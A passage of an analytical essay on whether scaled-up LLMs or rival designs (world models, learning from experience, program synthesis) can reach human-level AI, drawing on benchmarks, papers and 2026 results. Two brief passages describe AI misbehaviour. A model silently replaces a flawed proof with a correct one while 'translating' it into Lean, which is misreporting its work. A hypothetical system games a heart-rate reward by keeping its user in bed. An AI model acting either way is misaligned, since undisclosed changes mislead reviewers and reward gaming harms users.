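| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
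| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities in 2023. Two years later, GPT-5 had made large gains on three of them, and only long-term memory storage was still at zero. A critic in 2023 who called reasoning or hearing a permanent gap would have been wrong. The total score can be misleading, however, because a system with full marks on everything except memory storage would score 90% and still forget each day's work.

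### Learning a new task from little data

The best-known tests of this ability come from ARC Prize, a foundation that grew out of a set of puzzles François Chollet published in 2019. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. For ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the foundation kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% that spring, Grok 4 about 16% in July, Gemini 3 Pro 31% in November and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77% in February 2026. Developers knew the format by then and could train on similar puzzles, so the later scores are weaker evidence of how well models handle unfamiliar tasks.

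ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must work out the controls and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. The best model at release scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

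The set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, used for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The other used OpenAI's own features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the history when it gets too long. The two headline figures also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the same "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI's features. With those features and the reasoning setting at "none", it still scored 96.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the standard set-up. The like-for-like increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

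OpenAI had found the same effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard software deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game from scratch each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company has an obvious interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support it.

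These results count against premise 3, because a fairly simple form of memory supplied most of what the model seemed to lack. With OpenAI's features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on that measure.

The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is human-level AI. Astra also needed a vast amount of training before it could learn each game quickly. In 2024 Meta trained a small model on fifteen trillion tokens, which would take a person about a thousand lifetimes to read, even reading day and night. Sutskever's complaint that models generalise worse than people is partly about the amount of initial training, which game scores don't measure. Whether that amount matters depends on the goal. Developers do the initial training only once, and an employer would care more about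 how quickly the finished model learns the job.

### Continual learning

Continual learning means learning from experience after a system is in use, and retaining what was learned. In an ordinary LLM, the parameters stay fixed once training ends. The model can use whatever is in its current input, but it loses anything it learned from that input once the input is gone. Developers could keep training the model on each day's work, but neural networks trained on new material tend to lose old skills. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s.

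Models usually make up for the missing memory by writing notes or summaries, storing them and rereading them later, as Astra did during the games. Hendrycks and his co-authors think such workarounds hide the lack of memory.

A new employee who takes in 150 words a minute over a 2,000-hour working year would take in 18 million words, or about 24 million tokens. A model that can hold a million tokens at once could hold about 4% of that, and would need summaries or searches for the rest. Much of what the employee hears is not worth remembering, so good summaries might be enough for facts and instructions. They are less promising for skills that people learn by practice and can't put into words.

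ARC-AGI-3 tests learning within one game, not whether a model gets better at a job over several months, which is what Karpathy and Sutton have in mind. The critics' second premise has more support for this ability than for the other three, and nobody has yet tested their third premise over a period that long.

### Predicting physical events

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues tested whether a network can form an accurate internal picture of a world by predicting sequences. They trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a second network to read the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. The second network was wrong on under 2% of squares, compared with about 26% when it read an untrained network. When the researchers altered the first network's activity to flip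 a disc, its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which showed that it had formed a picture of the board and was using it to predict moves.

The other experiment, by Keyon Vafa and colleagues in 2024, used turn-by-turn taxi routes in New York. The networks almost always gave legal next turns. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the predictions implied, it included streets that could not exist. When they closed 1% of the streets, one network's share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

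The training data may explain much of the difference. Li's network learned from randomly generated games, which include many strange positions. Vafa's team likewise found that networks trained on random journeys recovered better maps than those trained on shortest routes. Sequence prediction can therefore teach a network how a small world works, but a high score on ordinary cases doesn't prove that the network has learned this. Both studies used small networks trained on one kind of data, so they can't settle what is inside Astra.

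The physical world is much harder to model than Othello. Google's Genie 3 generates interactive scenes from a text prompt, but Transformer reports that they last only a few minutes and allow little more than walking and jumping. World Labs, a start-up that makes a similar system, admits that generated cities can look flawless from above but fail when someone tries to drive through them.

Driving shows how much practice machines need. A learner in Florida has to log 50 supervised hours, or 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as many, plus billions in simulation. The ratio overstates the gap, because the learner has already spent some 16 years seeing and moving, and Waymo's system may have needed far fewer miles than it has travelled. Still, the skill is narrow, since the driving system can't write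 an essay and language models can't drive.

A chapter of the research society AAAI's report on the future of AI research (2025) covers robots and other AI systems with bodies. It argues that acting lets a system test what causes what, while watching alone teaches it which things occur together. But it also concludes that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about causes, and that there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles to building robots with human-level ability. In a test of Meta's V-JEPA 2, which is based on a design LeCun favours, a robot moved objects it had never seen before.

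Premise 1 is weakest here, because some definitions of human-level AI don't require physical skill.

### Forming new concepts

Yuan Cao, formerly of DeepMind and now head of the start-up Unreasonable Labs, told Transformer that an LLM is like a very dense net whose holes shrink with more data but never disappear. He thinks that because a trained model's parameters are fixed, it can only recombine what it has stored and can't produce a truly new idea by itself.

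That conclusion doesn't follow from fixed parameters alone. A pocket calculator has fixed circuits and still produces sums that nobody stored in it. A model that writes down an intermediate result and reads it back also has new material to work with. During the ARC games, Astra invented its own shorthand for the objects and rules of each game, which is a modest kind of concept formation. Cao's company offers a butterfly-inspired lattice as an example of what its system can invent, but Transformer's staff got something similar from an ordinary LLM.

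Mathematics provides a harder test. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers software can check. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI reported 98% for Astra on a corrected set of 43 problems. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had issued the corrected set after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and has access to many of its problems. Problems that nobody had solved are better evidence, because their answers could not have leaked.

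OpenAI's models produced many such results in 2026:

| Result | State of checking in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ten results by an internal version of Astra | A computer-checked proof for each |
| Navier–Stokes equations, September | A computer-checked proof that differs from the written one |
| 722 manuscripts, 6 October | Computer-checked proofs for about 42% of the main results; three manuscripts withdrawn |
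| Kakeya conjecture and Exponential Time Hypothesis, 26 October | Proofs released for experts to examine |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, 26 October | A 1,147-page proof withheld while five physicists review it |

The computer checks use Lean, a language in which software can verify every step of a proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error in one manuscript also invalidated two that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and thought seven were relevant. One of those seven had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects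 most of the manuscripts to prove correct or fixable, but also expects errors, some possibly serious, among those without Lean proofs. He wants OpenAI to publish its failures too. OpenAI says there are thousands, and without them nobody outside the company can work out a success rate.

A Lean proof of a theorem doesn't show that the written proof it was translated from is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave Astra a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate the argument into Lean, Astra replaced it with a correct one without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. The same team found mismatches between the written proof and the Lean version in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. For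 example, one bound uses four extra derivatives in the written proof but needs five in Lean. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. For judging what models can do, the truth of the theorem matters more than the state of the write-up.

It is harder to judge whether any of these proofs contains a new concept. One of OpenAI's models used tools from algebraic number theory, a field far from geometry, to disprove a conjecture about distances in the plane. The connection was surprising, but the tools already existed. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of the ten Astra results relied on ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Human mathematicians also build mostly on existing ideas, though they are expected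 to credit their sources. A clearer sign of a new concept would be a definition or method that a model stated first and that mathematicians then adopted for their own problems. Adoption takes time, and some mathematicians can barely follow the manuscripts. The evidence already refutes the stronger claim that present methods can only reproduce results people have already found.

### Expert opinion

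The figure critics cite most often comes from a survey for the AAAI report. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Of the survey's 475 respondents, about 67% were mainly academics, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students.

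Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% answered those on AI with bodies, so the 76% figure probably describes a self-selected part of the 475 respondents. Academics may be freer than company staff to doubt a company's plan, but they also have less access to its newest models. The survey is also old for this field. AAAI published it in March 2025, when the best ARC-AGI-2 scores were in single figures and FrontierMath Tier 4 did not exist.

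In the same survey, nearly 62% of those who answered the reasoning questions thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules. That consensus has quickly become hard to interpret, because Astra now writes its own symbolic notation and has Lean check its proofs. Supporters of scaling can say that the network learned to do this, while those who favor symbolic methods can reply that it needed symbols.

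Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is closer to the middle. In an interview that Transformer quotes, he said existing techniques might reach AGI "with some innovation", and that there was a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey is newer than AAAI's, but its median dates don't show which methods the forecasters expect to work.

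### Doubting scaling and doubting that there is a path

The 76% figure measures doubt that scaling up present methods will be enough to produce human-level AI. People sometimes cite it as evidence that nobody knows how to build such a system, which is a broader claim. A researcher who thinks developers need to scale up present methods and also solve continual learning would answer "unlikely", even though that researcher can name the one missing part. Sutskever doubts that scaling is enough, but told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person might be five to 20 years away. LeCun and Sutton each have a different design in mind.

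The meaning of "scaling" has also changed. In 2022 it mostly meant larger networks and more text. By 2026 it usually included heavy reinforcement learning, tools and automatic summaries of past work. As a result, people who said in 2022 that larger networks would not be enough and people who said AI companies would get much further without abandoning LLMs could both claim to have been right. A useful forecast has to specify what counts as a present method and what counts as a new idea.

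On the other hand, knowing that one idea is missing doesn't put it within reach, as Szilard's long search for the right element shows.

### The record of past predictions

Critics have often been wrong about particular tests. In January 2022, LeCun said on a podcast that a language model, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, ordinary chatbots answered such questions correctly, although answering in words is easier than predicting the motion on video. Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, but he was right that models would go on making confident mistakes.

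AI enthusiasts have long predicted too early that machines would take over whole jobs. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ radiologists. Elon Musk promised a million robotaxis by the end of 2020.

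These examples are famous because they failed visibly, so they can't give a fair error rate for either side. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has few resolved forecasts for checking a forecaster's accuracy. In one small exception, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters in 2021 to predict benchmark scores a year ahead. They expected 57% on the MMLU exam and about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but the best models scored 67.5% and 50%. These forecasters had no public position to defend, and they still underestimated progress on tests. But human-level AI, by any of the usual definitions, is closer to doing a whole job than to passing a test, and enthusiasts have tended to predict too early that AI would do whole jobs.

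## Other proposed designs: world models, learning from experience and symbolic programs

Several critics of LLMs are trying to build other kinds of AI. LeCun wants models that predict what will happen in the physical world and use those predictions to plan. Sutton and David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind from 2013 to 2026, want systems that learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human text. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, wants systems that solve a new problem by writing a short program for it. All three designs work in small settings, but their supporters have not yet extended them to ordinary human work.

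### World models that predict representations

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes a design for world models called the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the next video frame. The more obvious approach is to train a network on video to predict every pixel of the next frame, which LeCun thinks wastes effort. When a car passes a tree, a viewer can predict where the car will be in a second but not where each leaf will be, and a model trained on pixels has to account for the leaves too.

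Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a small and complete example, with LeCun as a co-author. An encoder network turns each image, about 150,000 colour values, into a list of 192 numbers called its representation, z. A predictor network takes the current representation and an action and outputs a guess, ẑ, at the next representation. Training adjusts both networks to lower the squared distance between the guess and the representation of the frame that really followed:

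‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

If the encoder gives every image the same 192 numbers, the predictor meets this objective perfectly but the model is useless. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPA has gone into preventing it. One earlier system, DINO-WM, uses a pretrained encoder and keeps it fixed. Another, PLDM, adds six more terms to the objective, which researchers have to balance against each other. LeWorldModel adds a single penalty, which is large unless the representations of many images spread out in a bell-shaped cloud. Checking the shape of a cloud in 192 dimensions is hard, so the software projects it onto 1,024 random lines and checks each line separately. A theorem from the 1930s guarantees that a cloud with the right shape along every line has the right shape overall.

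The finished model has been trained without rewards. To use it, someone supplies a picture of the goal, which the encoder turns into a representation. The software then draws 300 random sequences of actions, runs the predictor forward through each, and measures how far the final prediction is from the goal. It keeps the best 30, draws 300 new sequences that resemble them, and repeats this for up to 30 rounds, comparing as many as 9,000 sequences in under a second. The agent carries out the best sequence, takes a new picture and plans again.

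In Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of 50 test cases, DINO-WM in 92% and PLDM in 78%. The gap between the first two is only two cases. LeWorldModel has a clearer advantage in speed, planning up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It has 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics chip. When the researchers also trained it to reconstruct the pixels, its success rate fell to 86%, which supports LeCun's view that pixel detail is a hindrance, at least on this task.

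Throwing detail away can also lose information a robot needs, such as the orientation of a key it has to turn. In a second task, a simulated arm had to move a cube, and the researchers could recover the cube's position from the representation almost perfectly but could hardly recover its orientation. LeWorldModel did slightly worse than DINO-WM on this task and worse than both rivals on the simplest test, moving a dot between two rooms. The rankings also depend on who runs the comparison. *UniJEPA* (2026), which introduces a successor, reports 74.6% for DINO-WM and 68.9% for LeWorldModel, with its own model just above both.

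### World models on real robots

The larger test used Meta's robot arms. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding patches of each clip and having the network predict representations of the hidden patches. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and the arm's movements. Finally, they tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, comparing it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded demonstrations, and in one laboratory also with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia.

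| Task | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

Each laboratory ran only ten trials per task, so the figures are rough. For example, the robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it, although the first task includes the second. But V-JEPA 2's lead over both rivals is too large to be luck. Its lead over Cosmos comes partly from speed, since Cosmos took four minutes to choose one action, while V-JEPA 2 compared ten times as many candidates in 16 seconds. Nvidia had not built Cosmos for this purpose, and Assran and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to control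 a robot with it.

The researchers also divided the pick-and-place tasks into steps for the robot. Besides the final goal, they supplied a picture of the gripper holding the object and another of the object near its destination. The software moved from one picture to the next on a fixed schedule. The researchers moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked.

Video generators such as Genie 3 have a different advantage. People can see what they predict, and other AI systems can practise inside them. In 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained an agent, Dreamer 4, entirely inside a learned model of the game Minecraft. It then obtained diamonds in the real game, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. No JEPA system has demonstrated a task that long. LeCun may be right that predicting pixels is wasteful, but Dreamer 4 shows that the approach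 can still work for long tasks.

### What the world-model path still lacks

The main gap is long-range planning. LeWorldModel looks ahead five steps, each a block of five actions. Over longer plans, small errors in one prediction carry into the next, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 plans of five steps and 10⁵⁰ plans of 50 steps. LeCun proposes planning at several levels. An upper level would predict coarse states over long spans, such as being at the airport and then being in Paris. Each coarse state would become the goal for a lower level, which would work out how to find a taxi, and a level below that would work out how to stand up from the chair. Nobody has shown how to learn such levels for open-ended tasks, and Maes and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

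Another gap is that all the published robot results so far use pictures to specify goals. A photograph can show where a cup should be, but not a successful product launch. Transformer reports that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend the method to cause and effect outside the physical world, such as in office work.

LeCun argues for continuing this work by comparing the data a child gets from sight with the data in text. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he told a conference in Paris in July that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. Elsewhere he has estimated that a child's optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. Over the 16,000 waking hours of a child's first four years, that comes to some 115 trillion bytes, compared with 90 trillion for 30 trillion tokens of text. But one second of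 video looks much like the next, so a byte of it teaches less than a byte of text, and people who are blind from birth grow up as intelligent as anyone else. The calculation therefore shows that video is a large untapped supply of data, but not that intelligence requires it.

On the scale from existence proof to working system, this path has a component list, small working versions of most components, and the beginning of a recipe. Assran and colleagues found that using eleven times as many videos raised the encoder's average score on recognition tests by one point, and that roughly tripling the parameters added another 1.5. But those tests measure whether the encoder recognises objects and movements, and nobody has a formula that relates video and computing power to the length of plan a model can manage. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model start-up Odyssey, told Transformer that today's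 general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". The video they need most shows people doing everyday tasks from their own point of view, and it is so scarce that start-ups pay people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry.

### Learning from experience

In present methods, reinforcement learning improves a model that has already learned most of what it knows from human text. Sutton and Silver want the knowledge itself to come from trial and error. The basic tool is a rule that Sutton worked out in the 1980s, the temporal-difference update. A system keeps an estimate V(s) of the total reward it can expect from each situation s. After every step it corrects the estimate:

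V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, α sets the size of the correction, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. For example, a chess program might get a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1 and α = 0.1. It estimates its position at 0.50. Its opponent then blunders, and the program estimates the new position at 0.80. The error in brackets is 0 + 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, so the estimate for the first position rises to 0.53. The program has learned from one exchange of moves, without waiting for the end of the game. If its next move wins, the error is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20, and the estimate for the second position rises to 0.82. The next time the program goes from the first position to the second, it will correct the first estimate towards 0.82. Over many games, the results change the estimates for earlier and earlier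 positions.

This is slow when the reward is far away. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 1,000 steps away is discounted to about 0.004% of its value.

The most famous demonstration of learning without human examples is AlphaZero, which Silver and his colleagues at DeepMind announced in 2017. It started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). For each position, a neural network produced a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations, using the network to decide which ones to follow and how good they were. After each game against itself, the program trained the network to give higher probabilities to the moves the search had favored and to predict the game's actual result, so the value estimates were learned from final results rather than from the step-by-step rule above. Search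 usually finds a better move than the network's first guess, so the network was usually trained on play slightly stronger than its own.

Training AlphaZero to play chess took nine hours on thousands of specialised chips and 44 million games. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. After training, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, and won 155, lost six and drew the rest.

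Board games suit this method in almost every way. The rules provide a perfect simulator, so practice is easy and mistakes do no harm. Every game ends with a clear result. The program plays against itself, so its opponent is always equally skilled. Even random play produces some wins, so the program can learn from the start. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, had to learn its own model of how each game worked, and it still matched AlphaZero at all three games. But it also had a definite score and unlimited practice games. A company that enters a new market can't make 44 million attempts, and it may wait two years to learn whether it made the right choice.

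### The era of experience and the Alberta Plan

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton describe how they would extend learning from experience beyond games. They argue that in mathematics, programming and science, AI has learned nearly all it can from human data, and they expect the next systems to differ from chatbots in four ways. A system would learn from one long stream of experience instead of separate conversations. It would act through instruments and software as well as text. Its rewards would come from measured consequences, such as a patient's resting heart rate, instead of a rater's opinion of an answer. It could also reason in ways that people don't.

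They offer a thought experiment for the last point. A system trained to imitate human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To get from the first explanation to the second, a system would have had to make predictions, run experiments and notice that it was wrong.

Their best evidence from outside games is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. In 2024 it helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It is a less pure example of learning from experience than AlphaZero, because it began from a pretrained language model. It also learned from a proof checker's feedback, which is as strict as the rules of chess.

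Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a system can satisfy a measured reward in ways its user doesn't want. For example, a system rewarded for lowering its user's heart rate could keep the user in bed. They suggest combining several measurements and adjusting the combination over time in response to the user's feedback. This brings back some of the human judgement they wanted to do without, although people would be judging results they have experienced rather than text they have just read.

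Sutton's longer programme is the Alberta Plan, which he published in 2022 with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski. The plan has twelve steps, and they thought of it as five to ten years of work. The first step is to learn continually from a stream of data when someone has already chosen the relevant features, and the second is to find the features automatically. Later steps add prediction, control and planning, then prototypes of a whole agent, and the final step is a system that increases the abilities of a person or another AI. The agent has no separate training period and learns in the same way throughout its life.

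The early steps have proved hard. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta showed that ordinary neural networks gradually lose the ability to learn new things. This is a separate problem from forgetting what they have already learned. The researchers trained networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks, one after another. In one experiment accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler linear model. They largely prevented the decline by reinitialising a small number of little-used units at every step, but they have not shown that this is enough for a system the size of an LLM.

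Learning from experience has produced working systems in games. For human-level AI, the approach is so far a list of components, and the Alberta Plan is unusually frank about which ones don't exist yet. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised more than $1 billion in April 2026 to pursue the approach without human data. According to Transformer, the company has no product and is unlikely to have one for quite some time.

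A system that learns without human data has to start with random actions, which almost never succeed outside games. Typing at random on a 30-key keyboard would produce a particular 100-character program once in 30¹⁰⁰ attempts, on average. Human text gets a learner past this stage. Silver's side can cite Go, where the first AlphaGo started from human games and a later version, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and beat it 100 games to none. That result shows that human data can become a handicap later. But every game of Go has a winner, so even a random player gets a signal each time. The result therefore doesn't show how to do without human data at the start when success is rare.

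### Programs as solutions

Program synthesis means searching for a program that fits a set of examples. Suppose [2, 1] becomes [4, 2], and [1, 3] becomes [6, 2]. The available operations are sorting in ascending order, reversing the list, doubling every number, adding one to every number, and dropping the first number. What should [2, 5, 3] become?

The software tries the shortest programs first. "Double" correctly turns [2, 1] into [4, 2] but wrongly turns [1, 3] into [2, 6]. None of the 25 two-step programs fits both examples. Among the 125 three-step programs, the search finds "sort, reverse, double", which gives [10, 6, 4] for the new list. Two other programs also fit, but they differ only in when they double and always give the same answer.

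Two examples were enough, and the answer is exact for lists of any length. An LLM that had seen only these two examples might also get the answer right, but nobody could read off the rule it had used or prove that it would work on a list of a million numbers. This is why Chollet likes programs. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much it practices. Finding a short program from two examples is efficient by that definition.

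Finding the right program is difficult because the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length. With k operations, there are kⁿ programs of n steps. Five operations and ten steps give about ten million programs, which a computer can test in seconds. A hundred operations give 10²⁰ ten-step programs, and testing them all at a million a second would take about three million years. In theory, a computer that tried every possible program in a sensible order would eventually find any solution a program can express, but this doesn't show that the search would finish in a practical amount of time.

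A neural network can make the search manageable by using the examples to assign a probability to each operation, so that the software tries the likeliest programs first. If the network gives the right operation a probability of one half at every step, finding a ten-step program takes about 2¹⁰ (1,024) attempts instead of 10²⁰. Saving useful combinations of operations in a library also shortens the search. Once "sort, reverse" is saved as a single operation, the puzzle above has a two-step solution, and the search covers at most 42 programs instead of 155. DreamCoder, a system that Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, used both methods and built up its own library as it solved problems. Chollet's company Ndea, which he and Mike Knoop announced in January 2025, is trying to combine the two methods on a much larger scale.

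### What hybrid systems have shown

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit rules or programs. In *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws*, Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) present it as a cheaper alternative to ever larger models. They argue that the field relies too heavily on data and computing power and that this shuts out everyone except large companies.

Some of the best results nevertheless come from a large company. In DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, a language model suggests extra points and lines to draw in a diagram, and a symbolic program deduces everything that follows. The 2025 version solved 42 of 50 past olympiad geometry problems. AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, uses an LLM to propose changes to a program, runs each new version and keeps those that score best. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications,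 one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. Both systems depend on a program that can separate good candidates from bad ones. Start-ups have fewer results. Cao's Unreasonable Labs raised $13.5 million in March 2026 for a neurosymbolic system that proposes scientific hypotheses, but according to Transformer, it is hard to prove that such a system can invent anything beyond what it learned in training.

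Results on Chollet's own puzzles give the idea mixed support. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried program synthesis with an LLM guiding the search. He had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle in the first ARC set and kept those that reproduced the examples. He got about 50% on the public test, far more than LLMs scored when they answered directly. A year later Jeremy Berman set new records on the first two ARC sets by replacing the Python programs with instructions in plain English. He had found that some rules are easy to describe in a sentence but very awkward to write as code.

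Rules in code also limited the symbolic AI of the 1970s. Transformer describes how researchers turned doctors' knowledge of bacterial infections into hundreds of if-then rules, which left out whatever the doctors couldn't put into words. Supporters of the hybrid approach answer that the neural network can now supply that missing knowledge. This division of labour is sensible, but the result then depends on a good network, which for now usually means an LLM.

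Program synthesis has produced working systems for narrow jobs, including a spreadsheet feature that has filled in columns from examples since 2013. It has one very large gap as a path to human-level AI, which is that people have to supply the first set of operations and a test for correct answers. Nobody knows how a system could invent both for itself in fields such as law or management.

### Whether LLM developers can absorb these ideas

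The three designs share a commercial problem, because the companies that build LLMs can copy anything useful that comes from them. This has largely happened already with learning from experience and symbolic programs. Leading LLMs train by trial and error on tasks whose answers can be checked, write and run code, and use Lean to check their proofs. This has happened less with world models, but Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to an LLM, which then answered questions about videos better than other models of its size. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, to study new architectures. The publication Transformer judges that LLMs look increasingly likely to reach some threshold of general intelligence before any rival can catch up.

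The critics can answer that companies adopt the parts that fit their current systems, and that continual learning fits badly. A company now serves the same parameters to all its users. If every user's copy learned separately, a model with 100 billion parameters would need roughly 100 gigabytes of storage per user, or 100 petabytes for a million users. Developers could instead store only small changes for each user, as they already do for some business customers. But those changes would then have to hold everything that an employee learns in a year.

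The arguments on both sides are more useful for identifying the missing steps toward human-level AI than for predicting which company will succeed. If an LLM developer solves long-range planning by adding a learned world model, LeCun will have been right about what was missing but wrong about having to start again. Anyone forecasting a path needs to know what is missing more than whether developers must start again.

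### RAND's case for funding several paths

In April 2025 RAND published *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence*, which recommends that the United States support several designs at once, supplementing LLMs with alternatives such as neural networks with the laws of physics built in and computing modelled on the brain. AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025) summarises RAND's reasons for doubting that larger LLMs will be enough. LLMs give wrong answers in a confident tone. They memorise, and fail when someone rephrases a simple problem. Good training text is finite, and the energy needed is becoming too expensive. RAND's concern was competition with China, so it assumed that reaching AGI sooner is desirable.

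The complaint about memorising is much less convincing after the new proofs and the unfamiliar games that models mastered in 2026. The limits on text and energy still apply. But there is a case for funding several paths even if none of these complaints is decisive. Suppose scaling has a 60% chance of success, three other paths have 5% each, and the chances are independent. Funding all four raises the chance that at least one succeeds to about 66%. If scaling has only a 20% chance, the other three raise the total to about 31%. The gain is smaller if the paths depend on the same missing idea, which they may well do, since all of them need a way to make long plans from reliable pieces.

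Shifting some spending from scaling to other approaches would worsen models only slightly, because scaling has diminishing returns. By Hoffmann's formula, training Chinchilla with 10% less compute would have raised its loss by about 0.004. A tenth of the cost of a large training run would fund a lot of research on other approaches.

History also gives some support. The Computing Community Consortium's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) points out that symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning each seemed to begin a new age of AI before newer approaches overtook them. Three cases are not many, though, and the successors built on earlier approaches, which one would also expect if LLM developers absorb the alternatives.

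A public funder would still have to choose among the paths. AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Fei-Fei Li's World Labs have each raised about a billion dollars, so a few million more would make little difference to them. Unreasonable Labs raised less than a seventieth as much, and the first steps of the Alberta Plan are basic research with no near-term product. Public money would probably add most to work like this, provided the funder accepts that most of the projects will fail.

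## Using AI systems to find the path

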